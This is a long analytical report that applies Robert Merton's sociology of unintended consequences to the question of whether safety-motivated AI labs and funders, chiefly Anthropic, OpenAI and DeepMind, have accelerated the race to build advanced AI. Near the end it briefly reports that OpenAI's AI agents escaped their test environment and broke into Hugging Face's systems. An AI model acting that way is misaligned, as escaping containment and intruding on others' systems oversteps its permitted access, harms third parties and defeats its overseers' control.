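# Latent functions of safety-motivated organizations in the race to build advanced AI

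## The organizations and the sociology of unintended effects

People who feared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) founded several of the organizations that build, fund and assess it. A safety-motivated organization is a company, funder, evaluator or institute that people founded or joined largely to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They worry that AI systems more capable than humans could pursue harmful goals, or enable a few people to do enormous damage, before anyone knows how to control the systems. Critics, some of them former employees, argue that these organizations have sped up the development they meant to make safe. Defenders answer that the development would have gone ahead anyway, led by less responsible people. Sociologists have studied institutions whose effects differ from their purposes since the 1930s, and their vocabulary helps to identify what the two sides disagree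 about.

The American company Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though personal conflicts played a part. According to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, they trained the first version of their AI model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public because they feared starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

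On November 19, 2026, Anthropic completed the largest public stock offering on record. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) put the company's market value at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. The prospectus devoted 93 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Outside the San Francisco headquarters, more than 100 protesters called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One protester's sign quoted a television sketch in which an actor playing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges the public to urge him to stop.

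METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, largely because AI was doing part of the work. In a television interview that Huamani quoted, Amodei compared the new pace to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He described Anthropic's policy as driving at perhaps 90 and using the rest of the gain to take more care. This is only a metaphor, but even the restrained speed in it is 50 percent faster than the old one. METR's finding concerns the speed of work inside one company. It doesn't show whether rivals sped up because of Anthropic, or whether AI would have advanced more slowly had Anthropic never existed.

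People who share the founders' fears now interpret these facts in opposite ways. Nolan quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top," hoping that a safer company's commercial success will push its rivals to adopt safer practices.

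### Who the organizations are

Anthropic is one of three frontier labs in the dispute. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. There are also funders, evaluators and career advisers around the labs who share many of the same concerns.

| Organization | Kind | Founded | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | Frontier lab | 2010 | To solve intelligence, then use it to solve other problems |
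| OpenAI | Frontier lab, at first a nonprofit | 2015 | To ensure that AI as capable as humans benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 2021 | To do safety research on the most capable systems and develop them responsibly |
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) | Funder | 2014 | To help others as much as its resources allow, including by reducing risks from AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funder | 2019 | To improve humanity's long-term prospects |
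| METR | Evaluator | 2022, as a team within another nonprofit | To measure whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | 2023 | To reduce the danger from AI systems that deceive their developers |
| 80,000 Hours | Career adviser | 2011 | To help people find careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems |

The aims differ more than the shared label suggests. Faster progress in AI is no betrayal of DeepMind's stated aim; it is close to being the aim, even though Shane Legg, one of the three founders, in 2011 named AI as the top risk of the century. OpenAI's wording commits it to a good outcome and leaves the speed open. Anthropic's staff tied themselves down further. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they wrote that they generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because they did not want to add to the rate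 of progress. Suppose, then, that someone proved each lab had brought powerful AI forward by a year. The finding would count heavily against Anthropic on its own terms, and hardly at all against DeepMind on the terms in the table. (Legg's private hopes are another matter.)

This report includes the smaller organizations because the labs draw on them. A funder's grants train researchers whom a lab may later hire. An evaluator's test can delay a model's release or reassure its buyers. Career advisers point capable graduates toward some jobs and away from others, and 80,000 Hours has advertised jobs at frontier labs. None of these groups trains a frontier model, so any influence they have on the race depends on how others use their money, findings or recruits.

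Three technical ideas recur throughout the dispute. Scaling means making AI models more capable by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. In 2019, several future founders of Anthropic helped show that the gains follow a predictable pattern. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, which makes it better behaved and also easier to sell. Recursive self-improvement, the target of the November protest, means using AI systems to build more capable ones with less and less human work.

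### Five sources of unanticipated consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert K. Merton gave five sources of unanticipated consequences, which are results that the actors did not foresee. These results may be welcome or unwelcome. The historian Muller explained in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that they are often systematic, because people act with incomplete knowledge inside institutions that shape what they do, and each decision changes the setting for the next.

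Ignorance is the most obvious source of unintended effects. People act before they know everything that affects the result, partly because some of it is unknowable and partly because finding out takes time they need for other things. Anthropic's staff acknowledged in 2023 that even the near-future behavior of AI systems is very difficult to predict.

Error differs from ignorance in that the actor holds a mistaken view. A common form is habit, in which people repeat a procedure that once worked even though circumstances have changed and it no longer suits them. The decision to hold Claude back in 2022 looks a little like this. Withholding a product prevents a race only if everyone else who could start one also withholds, and another lab released its own product within the year. But the founders may have known the odds and thought even a small chance of delaying the race was worthwhile, in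 which case the decision was a bet that failed rather than an error.

Merton called his third source "the imperious immediacy of interest," in which the actor wants the intended result so badly that he chooses to disregard other effects. Muller distinguished this from ordinary ignorance because the urgent interest narrows what the actor bothers to look at. A company that must raise money for its next model has such an interest. So does a company with new shareholders, and Huamani noted that Anthropic's now press it for profits. But having the interest doesn't prove that a company disregarded other effects. If a company fills 93 pages with risks, it or its lawyers have at least looked at them.

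People may also fail to consider the consequences of an act because they feel that a basic value requires it. Merton took his example from Max Weber's account of early Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and spent little out of religious duty and grew rich as a result. Their wealth then eroded the austerity that had produced it. A researcher who feels a duty to be present where others are building dangerous AI may likewise stop weighing the consequences. Merton's category cannot establish whether particular founders reasoned this way, which would take evidence from their letters and memoirs.

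The last source is prediction. A public forecast can change the situation it describes, because people respond to it. Merton cited Marx's forecast that workers' misery would grow. The forecast encouraged workers to organize, which helped keep their misery from growing as he had predicted. Muller offered the older case of the prophet Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy them. They believed him, repented and survived, so the prophecy failed. In 1948 Merton added the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

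Both kinds of prophecy matter for AI. Warnings of catastrophe may lead companies and governments to take precautions that avert it. Forecasts that somebody will soon build enormously powerful AI may also persuade people to build it first, and may have contributed to the founding of every lab in the table. Self-defeating prophecies are hard to judge afterwards, because a decade without disaster is consistent with both a successful warning and a mistaken one.

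### Function, motive and the unit

Merton's 1936 essay dealt with actions, while his theory of functions, published in 1949, deals with lasting practices and institutions. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957 reprint) defines a function as an objective consequence that helps a specified unit to adjust or adapt, where the unit may be a person, a subgroup or a whole social system. A manifest function is one that the participants intend and recognize. A latent function is one that they neither intend nor recognize. *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, a selection of passages from the 1968 edition, uses the word dysfunction for a consequence that lessens a unit's adaptation. Dysfunctions can also be latent.

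The standard illustration is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. Meteorologists agree that the ceremony does not produce rain. Merton dismissed "superstition" as name-calling that does not explain why the Hopi continue the practice. The ceremony brings scattered members of the group together at regular intervals for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging to one another. That would be a latent function, and it could help explain why the ceremony persists without producing rain.

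He drew the same lesson from a factory, Western Electric's Hawthorne works, where investigators spent about two and a half years studying how lighting affected workers' output. Output rose both in the group whose lighting they changed and in the control group. The investigators had been measuring the intended effect, and only later thought to study the experiment's social effects on the workers as a group: how they saw themselves, and how they got on with each other and with the people in charge of the test room.

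Explaining a frontier lab by calling its leaders hypocrites repeats the mistake Merton criticized in accounts of the Hopi rain ceremonies. The label may be fair, but it does not explain why talented people keep joining, why investors keep funding the lab, or why it carries on after its critics have made their case. The comparison is limited, because nobody accuses the Hopi of causing drought, while critics of safety-motivated labs hold that the effort to make AI safe has brought the danger nearer. That is a much stronger charge than failure, and it needs evidence about the danger as well as about the group.

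Merton introduced the new terms chiefly to stop people from confusing motives with functions. In the 1949 essay he wrote that "the motive and the function vary independently." Founders' sincere fear of AI is therefore no evidence that their lab makes AI safer, and if the lab turned out to have made AI more dangerous, that would be no evidence that they were insincere. Public arguments about Anthropic often confuse the two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," in words that Huamani quoted. One can accept that accusation and still believe that nobody at either company wants a catastrophe, and even believe Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" over safety.

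In Merton's usage, calling a practice functional is incomplete without naming the unit it is functional for. Merton pointed out that one practice can serve some groups in a society and harm others. The same difficulty appears in a sociology dictionary's entry, *unintended or unanticipated consequences*, as two questions: "Dysfunctional for whom?" and "Performing a latent function for what?"

Whether Anthropic's growth counts as a benefit depends heavily on the unit considered. The Amodei siblings have benefited greatly, at least on paper. Huamani reported that each was worth just over $14 billion before the offering and almost $23 billion on the afternoon of the first day. Charities may also benefit, since the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledge is not binding. Early investors did well, but people who bought at the close of the first day did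 not, because by November 28, according to Nolan, the company's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. Investors are therefore too varied to treat as a single unit. For the AI industry as a whole, the record sale of shares is a sign that the public will pay for more growth of this kind.

Now suppose the growth has also sped up AI development beyond anyone's power to control it. Merton's units are people and social systems, so this is a dysfunction for those who want AI developed safely, or for the public whose safety is at stake. The same acceleration may be a function for shareholders, chip suppliers, or a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. An effect opposite to an organization's stated aim therefore harms one party but may benefit another, and the party that benefits may have more say in whether the organization survives.

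Merton allowed that a practice may last because it serves a subgroup powerful enough to keep it going, however badly it serves everyone else. But in the 1949 essay he also cautioned against assuming manipulation by the powerful whenever a practice misses its declared purpose. For the labs, then, identifying somebody who profits is only a start. One would also have to show that those who profit can steer the company. This is not obvious in Anthropic's case, because it is a public benefit corporation, legally bound to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, and no company of that type had gone public at anything near its size.

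Three claims about a lab's harmful effects require different kinds of evidence. The first is that the lab had a harmful effect on AI, and testing it requires some estimate of how events would have gone without the lab. The second is that this effect helps to keep the lab going. For example, faster progress might raise revenue, which then funds the next, larger model. Evidence for this feedback loop would be found in budgets, investment and hiring. The third is that somebody intended the harm, and the evidence would be letters, minutes and testimony. Many critics hold the first claim while rejecting the other two.

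An unintended effect can become a motive over time. In the dictionary entry's example, a child throws a tantrum to get an ice cream and happens to win the adults' attention, and the next tantrum may be for the attention. Similarly, a company might make a safety announcement for its own sake and gain favorable coverage and good recruits, then make the next announcement partly for those benefits. A latent function could therefore become a manifest one without any change in outward behavior, though showing that this has happened at a particular lab would need evidence from the record.

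### Foreseen but not wanted

Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences in 1936, but later sociologists mostly wrote of "unintended" ones. In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, Frank de Zwart (2015) argued that treating the two words as interchangeable has hidden a class of results that people foresee and do not want, but accept. For example, a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient's hair to fall out but does not intend it.

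The distinction matters here because several founders of AI labs foresaw a race. OpenAI's 2018 charter, written while Dario Amodei worked there, warns that the last stages of development could become a competitive race with too little time for safety. Anthropic's 2023 essay includes a similar warning about races between corporations or nations. It also describes the need to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies." Anthropic's own staff thus stated nearly the whole case against the company before most of its growth. They also described the opposite danger, that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier.

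The evidence does not establish that the founders knew what would happen. They could have foreseen that races may break out without foreseeing that their own company would feed one, or by how much. The 2023 essay is good evidence that the company recognized the general danger and its own possible part in it, but the essay does not estimate the size of the effect and dates from two years after the founding. The decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is somewhat earlier evidence, and it suggests that the company took the risk seriously enough to give something up to reduce it.

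Still, de Zwart's distinction changes the argument in two ways. Ignorance, the first and most excusable of Merton's sources, becomes a much weaker explanation of the race, and the dispute shifts to whether the founders judged the trade-off well and took adequate precautions. It also becomes doubtful whether acceleration can be a latent function at all. Merton defined a latent function as both unintended and unrecognized, so an effect that a company's staff discuss in print does not qualify. Muller used the term more loosely, for consequences that are unintended *or* unrecognized, and acceleration could count under that definition. The stricter definition suits this subject better because it reserves "latent" for effects that the participants have missed. A good candidate would be some service that safety work performs for the rest of the industry and that safety researchers have never noticed.

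### Four positions

Some critics hold that founders who feared AI intensified the race by building new labs to compete in it. The labs' defenders hold that careful developers at the frontier reduce the danger, because less careful ones would otherwise set the pace and the standards. Other critics argue that safety work, whatever it achieves technically, makes the industry acceptable to the public, regulators, investors and recruits. Some skeptics object to the term "function," arguing that a harmful effect doesn't count as one until somebody shows how it helps to keep the organization going.

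## The case that safety-motivated founders intensified the race

OpenAI and Anthropic both exist because their founders did not trust the developers ahead of them. OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind once Google owned it, and Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI. Both times, people who feared what a careless developer might do became developers themselves, and others who shared the fear funded or joined them. Critics argue that these founders intensified the race even though they were sincere, because each decision to start a lab looked reasonable to the group making it but gave every other group one more rival to outrun.

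### DeepMind's first backers

In 2010 DeepMind's founders mainly needed money, and were not reacting against another lab. They found the money among people who already expected machines to overtake humans. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Shane Legg took his cofounder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in that future, and introduced him to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credited Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel, and with inspiring one of the company's founders.

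Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning against advanced AI, but by Hagey's account he initially wanted to speed it up. The official mission of the institute he helped found in 2000 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," a wording that the *Timeline of AI safety* dates to the years before 2007. The institute later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In those years, people who worried about the technology went to the same conventions as people who wanted to build it, and some belonged to both groups.

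In December 2010 Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to the financial news site Blockworks. Selling so much of the company for so little suggests that Hassabis had few other offers (a prominent AI researcher had told him his plan was "just nonsense"). If so, Yudkowsky's introduction mattered more than the sum implies. Thiel is a poor example of an investor motivated by fear of AI, though. He gave money to AI safety for years, but another *Book review* of Mallaby's history attributes his interest in DeepMind partly to its being a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and, surprisingly for that date, too mainstream.

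Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, fits the critics' story better. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) traced his concern about AI to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, hoping that investors like him could steer a technology he considered a threat. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. His fund ended up with only about 1 percent of the company, which gave him little influence, and Google bought all of DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis had little enthusiasm for joining Google but disliked the constant fundraising even more.

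Ignorance best explains this step among Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences. In 2010 nobody could tell which small company would matter, let alone who would own it four years later. The founders of the next lab had less excuse because they could learn from DeepMind's example.

### OpenAI as the answer to Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI," in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-style rewards if it worked. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement."

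Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies made the exchange public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages. Each side released what helped its case, so the collection has gaps. But the founders wrote these emails to each other at the time, which makes them better evidence of motive than their later interviews.

Altman's first message closely fits Merton's last source, prediction. Altman reasons from the forecast that nobody can stop AI to a project to build it. The forecast may still have been right, since Google was already building AI. But each new project makes the forecast more accurate, so we can learn little from its success about whether it was true when Altman made it.

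OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before OpenAI was publicly announced. On the morning of the announcement, December 11, 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers," and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An email from Greg Brockman, another founder, shows that the next day OpenAI added $100,000 to its founding staff's offers of $175,000. Two months later Musk urged Brockman to pay whatever it took, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind." He said DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was causing him extreme mental stress.

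In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court exhibits, warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. The correspondent objected to publishing research openly, not to founding a lab, but this was still a direct warning of an unintended effect. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, took it seriously. He replied that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He proposed becoming less open as the technology got closer, but said that sharing was the right strategy in the meantime, at least "for recruitment purposes." Musk answered "Yup." They knew of the risk, so their choice looks more like what Merton called the immediacy of interest than like ignorance, except that Sutskever did consider the risk before putting off dealing with it.

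In a July 2017 memo, Sutskever wrote that to build safe AI, OpenAI needed to have the best results in the field every year, go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." Nothing on the list concerned safety research. The memo is some of the critics' best evidence because it shows a safety aim being turned into a plan to win. However, the memo was about resources, and safety had its own team.

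In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a lab might be "making things worse" if it published its work but couldn't match Google's spending, because Google could copy any advance and run it at greater scale. Worried that OpenAI was accidentally helping its rival, he proposed making it bigger by attaching it to Tesla, whose profits could pay for the computing.

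On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On the stand, Altman repeated the founders' original rationale that no one person should control AI as capable as humans, "no matter how good their intents are" (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

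### Thirty million dollars from a safety funder

Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment so that it would not look hopeless beside Google, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The nonprofit raised much less. According to company figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

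One of the other donors was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which had made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, it gave an eighth as much that year, $3.75 million, to MIRI, an institute that was warning about AI. If OpenAI's figure for other donors includes the $30 million grant, Open Philanthropy supplied up to a third of that money.

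The funding may have given Open Philanthropy a little leverage for a while. In September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit structure, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis passed on news from Altman that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the idea. Karnofsky had tentatively offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The founders dropped the plan that month, but they also had other reasons, chiefly a fight with Musk over control. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a profit-making arm anyway.

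### Anthropic as the answer to OpenAI

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought its leaders neglected safety and, as Nolan heard from several former employees, weren't trustworthy enough to control so powerful a technology. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei first raised the idea of leaving with his friend Jared Kaplan, who had led the research on how scaling improves models, and then with his sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark and a few loyal colleagues. They felt hurried ("We're on a clock, you know?" one of the people who left told Hao) because the scaling research implied that a frontier model would cost more every year, and a company that started late might never catch up.

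Hao accepts that safety was a real reason for the split but thinks it was also about power, and that Amodei wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values. The two motives are hard to separate, because someone who believes his values are safer will want control for reasons of safety. The effect of time pressure is easier to interpret, since a founder who has only months to act won't spend them studying how a third lab would affect the other two.

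Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei had left OpenAI, and he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor he had thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation." He declined a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member who had once run MIRI. By April 2023 he thought the plan had failed. He said Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building advanced AI.

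Tallinn foresaw the competitive effect of investing in Anthropic, disliked it and invested anyway, so he acted neither in ignorance nor by mistake. He has since defended the decision by arguing that Anthropic would have found venture capital without him, perhaps at a better price. He thinks the founders took money from people like him mainly to keep the profit motive from dominating early on, and he grants that having such investors may have helped the company recruit. If he is right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, his investment made little difference to whether the company existed, and critics would do better to examine the endorsement that came with it.

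More money came from the same circles in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, invested $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Nolan reported that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement, and that most came from the AI safety community. The career adviser 80,000 Hours has kept recommending the company to engineers. Its job board lists only Anthropic positions with some connection to safety, but a company can move people to other work after hiring them.

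By the spring of 2023 Anthropic had also taken $300 million from Google. OpenAI's founders had set out to keep Google from controlling AI alone, and Google was now partly funding the people who had left OpenAI over safety.

### How distrust adds competitors

| Lab | Whom the founders distrusted | Early backers with ties to AI safety | Corporate backer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind (2010) | No rival lab | Thiel's fund, $2.3 million; later Tallinn, about 1 percent | Google, which bought it in 2014 |
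| OpenAI (2015) | DeepMind under Google | Musk, under $45 million; Open Philanthropy, $30 million | Microsoft |
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI's leaders | Tallinn and others, $124 million; FTX, $500 million | Google and Amazon |

Critics see a simple mechanism in this history. Some people who closely follow the leading lab decide that its leader is unfit to control a dangerous technology. They believe that the technology is coming regardless and that campaigning against it is futile, so they start their own lab. The new lab has influence only if it stays near the frontier, which takes scarce researchers and a great deal of computing power, so it bids up salaries and gets funding from a giant company. The leader its founders distrusted is still there and now has a competitor to watch. A few years later, some of the new lab's staff may come to distrust their own leader and repeat the process.

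Musk went through the cycle himself. In 2017 he sought majority ownership and initial control of a for-profit OpenAI. In a message quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman refused because he might end up with "unilateral absolute control" over the technology, and reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship." Musk left the board in early 2018. By OpenAI's account, he started a rival, xAI, in March 2023, around the time he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

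Anthropic's founders may have been right to distrust Altman and still have made the race worse by competing with him. Hao reported that Amodei and others had complained to individual board members about Altman's manipulation of colleagues. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

However, a new lab takes researchers from existing ones, which slows them down if talent is scarce. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google, and Anthropic took much of the team behind OpenAI's language models. Whether another competitor speeds up the whole field depends on how much money and urgency it adds, compared with how much it diverts from other labs. The order in which the labs were founded doesn't settle this, though it does show that the founders expected to compete and that the people around them accepted this.

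Merton's category of error fits the third founding, Anthropic's, better than the earlier ones. He had in mind the habit of repeating a procedure that once worked, and here it isn't clear that the procedure had ever worked. Anthropic's founders had worked at a lab that was started out of distrust of the field's leader, and they saw it take the lead and lose their trust. They would answer that they knew what had gone wrong and designed Anthropic to avoid it, for example by making it a public benefit corporation.

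### Remmelt Ellen's "moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported young researchers through AI Safety Camp, made the fullest case against Anthropic's founders in 2025. He followed eight people who had worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He judged that they "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists" from the start. An accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible, but Ellen is describing the effect of their choices, not their intentions.

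Ellen divides the record into five courses of action. The group scaled up OpenAI's language models, including GPT-3, and then founded Anthropic, which competed on capability. Anthropic lobbied for light and largely voluntary rules and built ties with the American military and its contractors. It also campaigned about risks it could address with little sacrifice, such as future job losses or help with bioweapons, while saying little about those that would require more, such as the US government's use of AI for surveillance. Ellen gives the most weight to the scaling and the founding of the company. He thinks each brought powerful AI so much closer that no later good deed could make up for it.

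His best evidence that Anthropic soon became an ordinary competitor is a pitch to investors that the news site TechCrunch reported in April 2023. The company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful then available. A month earlier, it had published the essay in which its staff said they did not want to speed up progress. Ellen says supporters in the safety community learned of the plan from the press.

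He also tries to explain why the community kept going along with this. Founders win support by promising to put safety first, but as their companies grow, they come to depend on large investors and need their early allies less. When the allies notice, they transfer their trust to the next set of founders instead of asking whether they should back labs at all. This is a version of the principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has his own interests and information.

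"This is not a balanced analysis," Ellen wrote, explaining that Anthropic's staff already argue their own side well and that a clear case against them was missing. He concedes that others at OpenAI, Sutskever above all, directed much of the scaling. He also calls Anthropic "definitely" less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, and admits that none of its products up to 2024 went far beyond what rivals offered. The last concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges, because a company trying to stay near the frontier without pushing it would have roughly that record.

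His verdict also depends on his belief that keeping fully autonomous AI under control is probably impossible, which many of his readers would reject. Because of this belief, he gives Anthropic's safety research little or no weight. Someone who believes the research might succeed could accept his entire chronology and still think the founders did the right thing.

### Competitive altruism

Unlike Ellen, who wrote as an outsider, Shaya Zarkesh wrote as a former Anthropic employee. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which was published on November 26, 2026, a week after the stock offering. The letter is gentler than Ellen's criticism and in some ways more damaging. It begins from the premise that the company's founders were sincere and that Amodei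 is, "deep down, driven by an immense care for the world."

Zarkesh writes about competitive altruism, the belief that staying ahead of rivals is a moral duty because one is more careful than they are. To people who believe this, any precaution that might lose their company its lead starts to look irresponsible. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind. He describes a company that was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Some safety policies also gave way to competitive pressure.

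The most original argument in Zarkesh's letter is that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors. If it justifies pushing ahead by saying that nobody else is fit to lead, then the better OpenAI's intentions look, the weaker the excuse for racing it. Zarkesh thinks the incentive affects individuals too. People who have built their identity on altruism find it extremely painful to consider that their work might do harm, and a low opinion of the other labs protects them from that thought. He says he didn't grasp the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

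This is close to Merton's category of basic values, but not quite the same. Weber's Protestants worked hard because their faith required it, regardless of the consequences. The employees Zarkesh describes think about consequences constantly, but their sense of duty distorts their estimate of how badly a rival would behave in the lead. This distortion is a better candidate for a latent function than acceleration is, because it helps the company by justifying its growth and would stop helping if the staff recognized it.

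OpenAI's founders and first recruits thought the same way years before Anthropic existed. On launch day in 2015, Altman told Musk that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind's offers "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side." Musk told the new staff that they were outgunned, "but we have right on our side." In January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in an email that also proposed growing from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020. He did add that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. These messages date from the time itself, so they are better evidence on this point than a former employee's memory.

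Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research on making AI do what people intend, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make the dangers known. More recently it let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay is hard to reconcile with his theory, because competitive altruism should rule out that kind of sacrifice. He might reply that it makes such sacrifices difficult but not impossible.

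Zarkesh nonetheless finds Anthropic's net effect hard to justify. He argues that the company has itself advanced the frontier, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who train their models on Claude's outputs. He worries even more that its hostile view of competitors and of China has held back cooperation. His example is a shared mechanism for slowing down. OpenAI had just published figures on how well its models predict text, which are among the industry's most closely guarded numbers, with no promise that anyone would do the same. Zarkesh reads this as a conciliatory gesture. He admits that OpenAI may favor the mechanism out of self-interest, and that there are reasonable objections to almost any such scheme. But he fears that Anthropic's staff won't be able to tell the reasonable objections from the convenient ones.

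That fear is hard to test, because a self-serving objection can be worded the same way as a sound one. Zarkesh is also only one witness. He had doubts before he left, and he then spent three months talking with people at other labs and in AI safety, who have their own biases. His claim that competitors now share many of Anthropic's worries does have outside support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing in September that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer." The same article also gives a reason for suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, so a dark view of a rival can be partly correct even when it is useful to the people who hold it.

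Governments reason this way too. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week, "because the Chinese won't pause."

### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon had made much the same diagnosis of Anthropic in September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), he moved in 2026 because he considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 in a statement that Revkin (2026) reprinted in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

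Coxon's comparison of his two employers bears directly on competitive altruism. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic they understood it well and raced anyway, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." In his experience, a better understanding of the danger gave people a stronger reason to be first. He called the result a "hubristic gamble" and said that nobody should launch it from a private company's Slack, the staff chat program. He did not think the gamble was inevitable. He thought a recent incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace.

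Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), responded publicly the same week. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here," that people at Anthropic do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than humans and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He thought the risk from current models was low.

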